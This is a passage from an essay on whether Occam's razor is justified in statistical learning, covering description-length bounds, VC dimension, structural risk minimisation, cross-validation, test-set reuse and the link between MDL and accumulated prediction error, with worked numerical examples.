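true error ≤ training error + √[(b(h) ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / 2m].

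Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give a version with ln(1/d) in place of ln(2/d), which is enough if one only needs to exclude a true error that is too high. For 10,000 photographs and d = 0.05, the margins are as follows:

| Length of the rule (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.42 |
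| 10,000 | 0.59 |

If a 100-bit rule mislabels 10% of the 10,000 photographs, the bound guarantees that its true error is at most 16%. For a 5,000-bit rule that makes no mistakes on them, the bound is 42%. Tossing a coin gives an error of 50%, so with this many photographs the bound is not useful for a rule longer than about 7,200 bits, however well the rule fits. A learner that memorizes 10,000 arbitrary labels needs 10,000 bits to write them out, so it gets no useful guarantee.

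The 95% applies to the procedure. If the biologist repeated the whole exercise many times, all the margins would hold at the same time in at least 95% of the repetitions. As Sterkenburg points out, it does not follow that the rule selected this time has a 95% chance of being within its margin. That conclusion requires a further step of reasoning, on which statisticians disagree.

A natural way to use the bound is to select the rule with the smallest sum of training error and margin. Some textbooks call this MDL, but Sterkenburg describes it as only loosely related to the usual MDL methods, and the two can select different rules. Suppose the 100-bit rule mislabels 12% of the photographs. A two-part code needs about 5,300 bits to identify its mistakes, for a total of about 5,400, so the faultless 5,000-bit rule has the shorter total and is selected. The bound is lower for the 100-bit rule,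 at 0.18 against 0.42, so minimising the bound selects that rule instead.

### Any code, if chosen in time

The biologist must choose the code before seeing the labels. Otherwise, the biologist could find a complicated rule that fits every photograph, invent a code that describes it in one bit, and calculate a margin of 0.015. That margin would be invalid, because Hoeffding's inequality in step 1 applies only to a rule chosen independently of the data.

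The derivation doesn't require the code to give short descriptions to rules that look simple. The biologist could assign the lengths at random and the bound would still hold. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, whose textbook Sterkenburg quotes, conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

The choice of language therefore matters less here than it did for the universal prior. A difference of 200 bits, which was enough to reverse the odds there, only widens the margin of a 100-bit rule from 0.06 to 0.10, and both margins are valid. Someone who can't decide between two codes can use both by adding one bit to each description to indicate which code it uses.

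The code does affect which rules get a useful guarantee. Suppose there are 2^5000 rules. A code that treats them all alike needs 5,000 bits for each, so every margin is 0.42. If the biologist instead picks any 2^100 of them as favourites and uses the first bit of each description to mark whether the rule is a favourite, favourites need 101 bits and the others 5,001. The margin falls to 0.06 for favourites and rises by less than 0.0001 for the others. The biologist therefore gains a strong guarantee if a favourite turns out to fit well, and loses almost nothing if none does.

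Grünwald has called this principle luckiness. It is a good reason to favour some rules, but the trade-off is the same whichever 2^100 rules the biologist picks. Any such set is a tiny fraction of all the rules, so a biologist who picks blindly has almost no chance of including a good one.

### Anti-Occam

In 1987 Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published a theorem that computer scientists have often presented as a justification of Occam's razor. They defined an Occam algorithm as one that quickly finds a short rule that fits all m examples. If the true rule takes ℓ bits to describe, the algorithm's rule may take at most ℓ^c × m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is less than 1, so the permitted length grows more slowly than the number of examples. They proved that, given enough examples, an Occam algorithm finds a rule that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its true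 error is very likely to be small.

The proof relies on there being fewer than 2^(L+1) rules of up to L bits. A rule with a true error above ε fits m examples perfectly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the probability that at least one such rule fits them all is below 2^(L+1) × (1 − ε)^m. For 10,000 examples, rules of up to 100 bits and ε = 0.01, this bound is less than one in a trillion.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann objects in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) that the proof uses only the number of rules. He proves a closely parallel theorem for an algorithm that considers equally many of the most complex rules. If the first theorem supports Occam's razor, the second should support an "Anti-Occam's Razor". The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed the problem in 1978, remarking that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2024, *Statistical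 Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: The Core Argument*). Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, likewise derives a bound for rules whose serial numbers are primes. Most of these rules are very long programs, but there are few of them, and a random set with the same density would work as well.

In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann's algorithm is not a real rival. If descriptions can be of any length, there are no "most complex" rules to choose. More seriously, a small set of rules is useful only if it contains the true rule or a close approximation. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest descriptions and gradually raise the limit until the set includes the true rule. A set of long rules offers no such assurance unless one already knows something about the answer. Someone who knew that the true rule's number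 came from a sparse family called the Ramanujan primes could learn the rule from few examples, however long it was, but without that knowledge nobody would think to search that family.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules more credible. They regard Occam algorithms as a practical way to search when one knows little. In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse to the 1987 theorem. They showed that an Occam algorithm can learn any class that some efficient algorithm can learn, provided that amending a rule in the class with a list of exceptions always gives another rule in the class. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) extends this result to algorithms whose limit on length does not depend on the accepted risk of failure. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis note, the converse shows that an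 Occam algorithm exists for such a class, not that it beats other learners.

Their reply gives a good reason to search in some fixed order, but that order need not come from a familiar language. They concede that any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could in principle replace length. A set of 2^100 rules that are long in one language becomes short in another whose first bit marks whether a rule belongs to the set. Preferring those rules is therefore anti-Occam in the first language but Occam in the second. I think Herrmann's objection succeeds for individual hypotheses.

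### Capacity

Simplicity has a firmer role as a property of whole classes of models than of individual models, because a class's capacity, the variety of patterns it can fit, does not depend on how its members are described. For yes-or-no classification, the usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can shatter, meaning that for every way of labelling those cases yes or no, some member of the class produces exactly that labelling.

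There are infinitely many rules of the form "yes if x is at most a", one for each number a. They can label a single case either way, but none of them labels the larger of two cases yes and the smaller no, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side have a VC dimension of 3.

What Sterkenburg and others call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory says that a class has a finite VC dimension V if and only if one margin covers all its members at once and shrinks to zero as examples accumulate, whatever the source of the examples. The margin is at most a constant times

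√[(V + ln(1/d)) / m].

V takes the place of the number of bits in the earlier bound. V can be small even when every member of the class is complicated. For example, a class of three polynomials of degree nineteen has a VC dimension of at most 1, because shattering two cases would take four rules.

The number of parameters in a family of curves can be very different from its VC dimension. The family of sine curves sin(αx) has one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension. Suppose a curve labels a case yes where the sine is positive and no where it is negative. Setting α = 1101π gives the cases x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels yes, no and no, because αx is then 110.1π, 11.01π and 1.101π, and the sine is positive for the first and negative for the other two. The last 1 in 1101 keeps the sines away from zero, and the digits before it, read from right to left, record the labels, with 0 for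 yes and 1 for no. More digits can record the labels of any number of cases.

AIC and BIC penalize this family for only one parameter, which understates its complexity. Description length avoids this mistake, because stating α precisely enough to fit the labels takes about one bit per label. Vapnik took examples like this to show that Occam's razor, understood as a preference for few parameters, is "misleading and perhaps should be discarded". Sterkenburg concludes more mildly that simplicity can reasonably mean low capacity, since a class that can fit any labels is complex in an ordinary sense.

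### The means-ends argument

Sterkenburg uses the theorem to justify simplicity by a researcher's goal instead of a belief about the world. Suppose a researcher wants a guarantee that the rule that best fits the examples will be nearly the best in its class. The researcher also wants a guarantee that the rule's training error will be close to its true error, which Sterkenburg calls "what you see is what you get". By the theorem, only a class of finite capacity provides both guarantees for every possible source, and lower capacity makes them stronger. The researcher therefore has a reason to choose a simple class, even if the truth is complicated.

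The first guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class, and in a poor class that rule may be bad. Taken to the extreme, the advice to choose a small class would mean using a class with only one rule, which leaves nothing to learn. Researchers avoid this extreme by relying on prior knowledge of which classes are likely to contain a good rule. When they have little such knowledge, as is often the case in modern machine learning, a class small enough for a useful guarantee may be too small to contain a good rule.

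Structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, relaxes the demand for a single small class. The researcher lists a series of classes, usually of increasing capacity, and gives each one a weight, with weights that add up to no more than 1. The method then selects the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. For a rule in the nth class, which has VC dimension V_n and weight w_n, the penalty is a constant times

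√[(V_n + ln(1/w_n) + ln(1/d)) / m].

If each class contains just one rule, the classes all have the same capacity, so only the weights distinguish between the rules, as in the description-length bound. Only capacity matters when the weights are equal.

In the 2026 paper, Sterkenburg asks what this gains over pooling all the classes and choosing by fit alone. In one example there are 100 nested classes with equal weights, and the nth has a VC dimension of n. The table compares the penalties for d = 0.05, by the formulas above:

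| Class that contains the best rule | Penalty, as a multiple of the penalty for the pooled classes |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.29 |
| 25th | 0.56 |
| 50th | 0.75 |
| 95th | 1.00 |
| 100th | 1.02 |

The guarantee is much stronger if an early class contains the best rule, and about 2% weaker if only the last class does. The researcher can find this bet attractive without believing that an early class is good.

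Sterkenburg admits that this may be little comfort to an unlucky researcher. Someone who divided up the classes because the pooled guarantee was too weak gains nothing from one that is 2% weaker still. The second guarantee helps here, because the researcher can use it to tell whether the series of classes was well chosen. If the selected rule comes from an early class and has a low training error, it is probably good. A high training error or a rule from a late class suggests that the series was badly chosen, and Sterkenburg then advises the researcher to "go back to the drawing board".

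That advice has a drawback that the argument omits. If the researcher draws up a new series of classes after looking at the examples, the series was not chosen in advance, as the bound requires. The original bound therefore does not cover the second attempt, unless the researcher included it in the plan from the beginning and reserved part of d for it. Otherwise the second attempt needs fresh examples.

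### Norton's objection

The philosopher John Norton holds that facts about the subject justify an inductive inference, and that talk of simplicity merely stands in for those facts. As Sterkenburg reports the argument, fitting a curve depends on three such facts: how the errors arise, which way of writing the curves suits the subject, and which families of curves correspond to the stronger or more probable processes and so should come first. For instance, someone fitting several years of daily temperatures does better with waves that repeat every year than with polynomials of increasing degree, because the Earth has seasons, a fact that no general preference for simplicity would have revealed.

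A comparison by Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues (2022), which Sterkenburg also discusses, seems to support Norton. They calculated how many examples a learner needs to be sure of picking the right class when one is simple and the other complex. Their bounds were better for structural risk minimization when the simple class had generated the data, and better for choosing by fit alone when the complex class had.

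Sterkenburg replies that a method can be worth using even if its order of classes does not match the facts. Structural risk minimization converges in the long run whichever class in the series contains the truth, and the table above shows that a bad order worsens its results only slightly in the short run. This answers the objection that the method has to assume a simple world, but it does not determine how to order the classes. Countless classes have a capacity of 25, for example, and the theorem gives no reason to put polynomials before yearly waves.

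Norton is therefore right about what makes the bound useful, but not about what makes it valid. The bound holds for any order of classes chosen in advance, provided the examples are independent draws from one source. Whether it is 0.16 or 0.42 depends on whether the researcher put the right classes first, and people usually learn which classes to put first from how well similar ones have predicted before.

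## The case for testing simplicity against held-out data

Researchers who use past predictions to learn which model classes to put first could judge models by their predictions at every stage and drop the preference for simplicity. People who take this empirical position think that simple models predict well in some subjects and badly in others, and that anyone with enough data to hold some out can find out which.

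In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguishes two claims, both called Occam's razor. The first is that simplicity is worth having for its own sake, for instance because people can understand and check a short model more easily. The second is that if two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will probably make fewer errors on new data. Domingos surveyed the arguments and evidence in 1999, and he accepted the first claim and rejected the second. People who want a short model for its own sake may knowingly accept some loss of accuracy, which people who take shortness as a sign of accuracy don't expect.

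One of Domingos's counterexamples is boosting, a method that combines many classifiers by a weighted vote. Each new classifier is trained with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. Adding classifiers often keeps improving accuracy on new cases even after the combination makes no errors on the training data, so the larger of two models that fit the training data perfectly can be the more accurate. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, the winner and the runner-up each combined over 100 models, and combining the two entries improved accuracy further.

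Evidence from decision trees, which classify a case by a series of questions, is mixed. Webb made finished trees more accurate on average by adding branches that left their fit to the training data unchanged. But Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled trees that fit the same training examples and found that smaller ones were more likely to be accurate. This pattern was statistically significant in most of the domains they tried. The two results are compatible because Webb chose the extra branches on the assumption that similar objects belong to the same class, so those trees were not typical large trees. In both studies, the researchers measured how size affected accuracy by testing trees on cases that had not been used to build them.

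Domingos also argues that the length of a hypothesis matters less than how the learner found it. A learner that tries a few hypotheses from a large set is less likely to overfit than one that tries many from a small set. Domingos accepts in *Beyond Occam's Razor* that the same hypothesis therefore has a different expected error depending on the search that produced it. A rule written down before seeing the data deserves more trust than the identical rule picked as the best of a million.

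### What simplicity stands in for

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton uses the example of prints on a beach to argue that knowledge of birds settles how many birds made the tracks. Nobody would attribute a single line of alternating left and right prints to two one-legged birds hopping in step, since one-legged birds are rare. Most people would attribute many criss-crossing tracks to a flock, since flocks are common, although one bird could have made them all by landing repeatedly. Choosing the simplest explanation, the one with the fewest birds, gives the right answer for the single line but the wrong one for the many tracks.

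Nineteenth-century astronomers fitted a new comet's orbit by trying a parabola first, then an ellipse, and finally a hyperbola. They started with a parabola because most comets follow very elongated orbits, which are almost indistinguishable from parabolas near the Sun, where people can see the comets. This order came from background knowledge rather than a general ranking of curves by simplicity, since no such ranking puts a parabola before a straight line or a circle. After fitting each curve, the astronomers calculated where the comet should appear next, and they moved on to another curve only if new observations contradicted the prediction.

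Norton only partly supports the empirical position. If every inductive inference needs support from facts about its subject, so does the inference from a good test score to future success. Norton adds that predictive accuracy is a lesser goal than truth. The Greek myth of Persephone is false, but it correctly predicted that barren seasons would follow fertile ones every year. An archaeologist who wants to know whether scattered bone fragments came from one source or two may have no more fragments to test predictions against.

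Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), reach a related conclusion by asking what scientists want from a simple model. Grünwald, whose defence of MDL appeared above, is one of the fifteen authors. They distinguish two properties:

- Parsimony by constraints means that a model can fit few patterns of data, which is close to having low capacity.
- Parsimony by components means that a model contains few causes, mechanisms or variables.

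A theory with many components can still leave little room for the data to vary. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, is an example because its predictions are extremely precise.

Whether a constraint improves prediction depends on whether it is true, or nearly true, of the subject. Assuming that an untested drug does nothing improves predictions if most untested drugs do nothing. Assuming that aspirin has no side effects would probably make predictions worse, because aspirin has well-known effects on the body. Dubova and colleagues report little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models with a few key variables. In brain research, however, overly simple models have led researchers to infer rhythms in slowly changing activity that had none.

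A model may need more components to explain an outcome than to predict it. Dubova and colleagues cite a demonstration with LEGO sets, in which the estimated relation between price and the minimum age on the box was positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model included variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. A model with age alone might predict prices fairly well and still mislead someone who wanted to know what age contributes to price. Held-out data can therefore settle whether simplicity helps with prediction, but researchers with other goals, such as explanation, need a different test.

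### A margin with no term for length

The biologist with 10,000 labelled photographs can test a rule without measuring its simplicity at all. The biologist fits the rule to 8,000 photographs and keeps 2,000 aside. Those 2,000 play no part in choosing the rule, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. For n test cases and an accepted risk d, the margin is

√[ln(2/d) / 2n] = √[ln 40 / 4,000] = 0.030

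for n = 2,000 and d = 0.05. If the rule mislabels 200 of the 2,000, the biologist can say with 95% confidence that its true error lies between 7% and 13%.

This is the description-length bound with the length b(h) set to zero, because only one rule is tested and all of d goes to it. The 5,000-bit rule had a margin of 0.42 when the same photographs were used to choose and check it. It now has a margin of 0.03, as would a rule of 100 bits or a billion bits.

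Holding out 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs leaves the biologist only 8,000 for fitting the rule. As before, the guarantee holds only if the old and new photographs are drawn independently from the same source.

### Cross-validation, step by step

With only 1,000 photographs, setting many aside for testing leaves far fewer for training, and cross-validation makes better use of them. Suppose the biologist wants to choose among 20 sizes for a decision tree.

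1. Shuffle the photographs and deal them into ten blocks of 100.
2. Set the first block aside, and fit a tree of each size to the other 900 photographs.
3. Count the mistakes that each tree makes on the block left out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other blocks. Every size now has a prediction for all 1,000 photographs, each from a tree that had not seen that photograph.
5. Add up the mistakes for each size and choose the size with the fewest.
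6. Fit one tree of that size to all 1,000 photographs, and use that one.

The procedure gives small trees no head start. If a small size wins, it wins because trees of that size made fewer mistakes.

However, nobody has tested the final tree. The scores come from ten other trees, each fitted to 900 photographs, and the final tree will usually be slightly better because it was fitted to more. The scores are also not independent measurements, because any two of the training sets share 800 of their 900 photographs. In 2004 Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score for every source of data.

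More recently, Stephen Bates, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani (2021) proved that for linear models fitted by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples of the same kind, not the error of the model in hand. They also found that the usual 95% intervals can contain the true error much less than 95% of the time. When they repeated cross-validation inside each training set to measure the variation these intervals miss, the resulting intervals had about the right coverage in many of their experiments. A lead of one or two percentage points for one tree size over another may therefore mean very little, even when it appears consistent across the ten blocks.

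### Test cases that resemble each other too much, or the future too little

Shuffling makes the blocks alike, which can make a rule look better than it is. Suppose the underwater camera takes bursts of ten frames, so that the 1,000 photographs show only 100 fish. After shuffling, a photograph in the held-out block has on average about eight frames of the same fish in the training set. A rule that copies the label of the most similar training photograph will score almost perfectly by recognising individual fish, but it may do no better than guessing on fish that are not in the training set.

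The remedy is a blocked split, which keeps all the frames of one fish in the same block. For records collected over time, the equivalent is to fit on earlier months and test on later ones, with a gap if neighbouring days are alike. Blocking usually makes the scores look worse, and it also shows that there are fewer independent cases than frames. If a rule gets either all of a fish's frames right or all of them wrong, the biologist has 100 independent cases instead of 1,000, and the margin for one fixed rule is 0.14 instead of 0.04.

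Leaks can also occur before the data are split. If the biologist uses all 1,000 photographs to choose the features that best match the labels, and then begins cross-validation, the labels in every test block have already influenced the rule. Each step that uses labels has to be repeated within each training set.

No way of splitting the data helps if future cases fall outside the range of all the data. Norton gives an example with points that lie almost exactly on the line y = x, for x between 0 and 0.9. Suppose a researcher records z = arcsin x instead of x, as scientists often do when they choose a convenient scale. The true curve is then y = sin z, which no polynomial equals. Polynomials of degree one to four still pass close to the points throughout the observed range but depart from the true curve just beyond it, so testing them on points from within the range would reveal little of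 the error. Choosing the simplest polynomial would not help either, because the straight line also fails, and the true curve counts as simple only on the original scale.

### Many candidates, one test set

Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a computer scientist, tells students about a person who gets a letter each week predicting the result of a football game. After five weeks, every prediction has been correct, and the sender asks for $50 for the next one. The recipient doesn't know that the sender wrote to 32 people, told half of them that one team would win and the other half that it would lose, and then split each group in half again every week. One of the 32 was certain to get five correct predictions.

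An honest comparison can also favor a candidate that did well only by chance. Domingos imagines 1,000 investment funds, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year. A particular fund has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating it ten years running, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62%, and a fund that does still has only an even chance of beating the market the next year.

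The union bound limits the damage by sharing the risk d equally among the candidates. With k candidates fixed in advance, all of their test scores lie within

√[ln(2k/d) / 2n]

of their true errors with probability at least 1 − d. For d = 0.05 the margins are:

| Test cases | One model | Best of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

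These are limits, and the typical inflation is smaller. If 1,000 models guess independently at yes-or-no labels, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of them will get about 53.6% right on 2,000 cases and about 66% on 100.

Picking one of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, and the margin in the right-hand column is the one the description-length bound gives for a 10-bit rule. So testing also involves a code length, but this one measures how much selection was done using the test set. The candidates themselves can be any length without changing the margin.

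The table applies only if the researcher lists all the candidates before looking at any score. In practice, people try a model, see its score, and use it to choose the next one. Suppose a researcher does this 1,000 times and learns each time only whether the latest model beat the previous best. Those answers could have led to any of about 2^1000 models, and the bound has to cover all of them. On 2,000 cases, the margin rises from 0.05 to 0.42.

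That worst case seems to be rare. For almost a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test sets from two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If repeated use of the old test sets had caused the fall, improvements on them should have shrunk on the new ones, but they grew. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and this small difference accounted for far more of the fall than years of reuse did.

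The surest way to avoid this problem is to set aside a fresh test set and use it only once, on the winner, which brings the margin for 2,000 cases back to 0.03. When data are too scarce for that, a researcher can use nested validation, which chooses and scores models on separate data in each round. The biologist sets aside one block of 100 photographs, runs the whole ten-fold selection on the other 900, and scores only the winning tree on the block set aside. After ten rounds, with a different block set aside each time, every photograph has been used to test a tree chosen without it. With 20 tree sizes, this takes 2,010 fits instead of 201. Because different rounds may choose different sizes, the resulting score measures the biologist's method of choosing trees.

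### When there are no data to spare

Defenders of simplicity can accept all of this and reply that held-out testing helps least when data are scarce, which is when people most need help choosing a model. Suppose a hospital has records of 40 patients with a rare disease and sets 20 aside for testing. One rule has a true error rate of 20% and another has 35%, and their mistakes are independent. On the 20 test patients, the worse rule will make fewer mistakes about 10% of the time and tie about 8% of the time. If the true error rates are 20% and 25%, the worse rule will make fewer mistakes about 28% of the time. Setting aside the test records also leaves both rules only half the data to learn from.

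Cross-validation solves the second problem better than the first. Leave-one-out fits each rule to 39 of the 40 patients at a time, so it uses nearly all the data for fitting, but the score still rests on 40 cases. A complexity penalty adds information from outside the sample, which can make the choice less variable if that information is correct. Michael Kearns and colleagues found in 1997 that whether a penalty chooses better than cross-validation depends on the task.

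Domingos supplies some of the best evidence for the defenders. In an experiment where sets of if-then rules over 64 yes-or-no features determined the true classes, a learner that searched for such rules did worse, with up to 1,000 examples, than naive Bayes, which wrongly assumed a much simpler boundary between the classes. Domingos concludes that "strong false assumptions can be better than weak true ones", because a flexible learner needs more data to avoid overfitting. The essay *Occam's razor is about using the past to predict the future* argues similarly that the razor is more useful to people who must wait years for the next observation. Those who can test a hypothesis quickly don't need its full discipline, since they will soon discover their errors.

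Dubova and colleagues agree that scarce, noisy data often force scientists to use simple models. Psychologists, for example, may detect only a linear trend in a relationship they believe is far more complex. But complex models are sometimes an option too. Climate scientists average the forecasts of dozens of complicated models instead of choosing one, and some models with more parameters than observations predict surprisingly well. A shortage of data also doesn't determine which simple model to use. Naive Bayes's false assumption worked well for those 64 features, and the experimenters knew this because they could generate as many test cases as they wanted.

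The hospital can't do that, but it can look at other diseases with thousands of records. Researchers could draw many samples of 40 patients from those records, let a simplicity rule and cross-validation each choose a model, and test the chosen models on the remaining patients. The more the rare disease resembles the common ones, the more reason the results would give to trust or distrust the simplicity rule on it. With only 40 patients, the hospital must judge that resemblance mostly from medical knowledge.

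## Description length as accumulated prediction error

The hospital with 40 patients could also test a rule on all of them without setting any records aside. It would predict each patient's outcome using only the records of earlier patients, starting with no data for the first, and add up the log losses. If the predictions come from a model class and its prior, the total equals the description length given by the marginal likelihood. Some statisticians therefore argue that trusting simplicity and testing it are not entirely opposed, because description length already scores predictions of unseen data.

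### One toss at a time

The argument rests on the chain rule of probability. The probability that a model class gives to a whole data set is a product, with one factor for each observation given those before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Taking logarithms and changing signs turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The left side is the code length from the marginal likelihood. Each term on the right is the model class's log loss when it predicts one observation from the earlier ones.

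For a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior, the prediction at each step follows Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), used above to illustrate Putnam's argument. If three tosses come up heads, heads, tails, the rule gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. If the tail comes first, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which also multiply to 1/12. With 60 heads and 40 tails in any order, the numerators multiply to 60! × 40! and the denominators to 101!, so the total code length is 100.1 bits.

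The fitted coin took 97.1 bits, so learning θ from nothing added 3.0 bits. The predictor has no complexity penalty, and the extra bits come only from its bad early forecasts. Leave-one-out omits those forecasts, so its total was only 98.6 bits.

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid based a general approach to statistics on forecasts of this kind, and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". In the same year Rissanen replaced the two-part code with a one-part code. As Grünwald explains, this avoided the awkward choice of how finely to round the parameters.

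The same reading applies to the universal prior. Its regret bound of K(ν) bits for a program ν limits the extra prediction error a learner can accumulate while discovering that program.

The total is a fair test only if the researcher fixes the class and the prior before seeing the data. The forecasting method also matters, because a forecaster who uses only the frequency so far will give tails a probability of zero after an opening head, and the first tail will then add infinitely many bits to the total.

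### Normalised maximum likelihood

The cost of learning under Laplace's rule depends on what happens. If all 100 tosses land heads, the rule costs 6.7 bits more than the best-fitting coin, against 3.0 bits for 60 heads. Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) is the code that makes this excess the same for every data set. Myung, Navarro and Pitt (2006), in *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, define it as

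P_NML(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ P(y | θ̂(y)),

where θ̂(x) is the parameter value that fits x best and the sum runs over every data set y that could have occurred.

Two coin tosses show how NML works. The best-fitting coin for each sequence gives two heads or two tails a probability of 1, and each of the two mixed sequences a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities add up to 2.5, so dividing each by 2.5 gives the NML probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Every sequence then takes log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.3 bits more to describe than it would with its best-fitting coin. No code has a smaller worst-case excess, because shortening the description of one sequence would mean lengthening that of another. Laplace's rule has an excess of 1.6 bits on two heads and 0.6 bits on a head and a tail.

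The logarithm of the sum measures the complexity of the class, since the sum is large when the class contains a good fit for many different data sets. For 100 tosses the sum is about 13.2, which adds 3.7 bits. The coin of unknown bias therefore costs

97.1 + 3.7 = 100.8 bits,

and the fair coin wins by 0.8. The refined MDL formula in the first section is an approximation to this figure.

Myung and colleagues trace the worst-case approach to Rissanen's view that statisticians should not assume that a true distribution exists. But for some model classes the normalizing sum is infinite, which leaves NML undefined unless it is modified. A forecaster can also split NML into toss-by-toss predictions, but must know in advance how many tosses there will be. After a first head, for example, NML gives a second head a probability of 0.800 if the sequence has two tosses and 0.795 if it has three.

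### A sum of cross-validation scores

Since Laplace's rule gives the same total in every order, one can average the chain rule over all orders. The term for the tenth observation, for example, becomes the average loss on one observation predicted from nine others, over every possible choice of the nine. That is a cross-validation score with n − 9 observations held out. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove the general result:

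−log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ.

S_p is the average log loss per held-out observation when p observations are held out, taken over all held-out sets of that size. For two heads and a tail, with a uniform prior, the scores are:

| Tosses held out | Tosses used for training | Average loss per held-out toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.252 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.333 |
| **Sum** | | **3.585** |

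The sum equals log₂ 12, which matches the probability of 1/12. Leave-one-out uses only S₁, multiplied by the number of observations. With 100 observations, the full sum covers more than 10³⁰ held-out sets, but a single integral gives its value. Fong and Holmes also prove that, up to a scale factor, log loss is the only score of its kind whose running total does not depend on the order of the data.

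The two methods can disagree despite the identity, because they weight the training sizes differently. Sₙ involves no training and depends only on the prior. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to use a validation set as large as the whole data set. Fong and Holmes add that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. They suggest training the model on some of the data before starting to count its losses.

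For the 60 heads, even a short preparatory phase changes the result. The table averages over all orders of the tosses:

| Tosses counted | Fair coin (bits) | Coin of unknown bias (bits) | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 | 100.1 | fair coin |
| Last 90 | 90 | 89.6 | unknown bias |
| Last 50 | 50 | 49.4 | unknown bias |
| Last one | 1 | 0.985 | unknown bias |

The unknown-bias model needs about 10.6 bits to encode the first ten tosses, and the fair-coin model has the shorter total description only because of those tosses. Leaving them out would reverse the result, and changing the prior can do the same. With the prior spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, which gave 98.8 bits in the first section, the unknown-bias model has the shorter description over all 100 tosses because it predicts the early ones better.

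Fong and Holmes show how large the effect of a prior can be. They generated 100 points from a straight line plus noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. The slope was 0.5. One prior gave the coefficients after the intercept a standard deviation of 1, and another gave them a standard deviation of 100. In the last column, the first tenth of the data is preparatory and the score is rescaled to 100 points. All figures are converted to bits, and lower is better:

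| Model class | All data, prior of width 1 | All data, prior of width 100 | After preparation, prior of width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 229.1 | 229.1 | 221.9 |
| Line (true) | 225.4 | 232.0 | 217.7 |
| Quadratic | 227.7 | 240.8 | 219.7 |

With the wide prior, the marginal likelihood is higher for the constant, although the data came from a sloping line. Making the prior a hundred times wider adds a penalty of about log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits per coefficient, and the penalty would grow without limit as the prior widened further. But the wide prior has almost no effect on predictions after the first ten data points. A researcher who picks a vague prior to be neutral actually puts the larger class at a heavy disadvantage.

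### Can a law gain support without limit?

Leaving out the early predictions also has a drawback, which *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018) illustrates with a simple example. In it, every raven observed so far is black. One hypothesis is a general law that gives black a probability of 1. The other treats the probability of black as unknown, with a uniform prior. After n black ravens, the marginal likelihood favours the law by log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 ravens and keeps growing as n increases.

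Leave-one-out predicts each raven from the other n − 1. The larger class gives each black raven a probability of n/(n + 1), so its loss per raven shrinks about as fast as n grows, and the law's total lead approaches 1.44 bits. Even after infinitely many black ravens, that lead gives the law odds of 2.7 to 1, or a weight of 0.731.

The limit is the same for a coin that lands heads exactly half the time:

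| Tosses, half of them heads | Fair coin's lead by leave-one-out (bits) | Fair coin's lead by marginal likelihood (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 9.6 |

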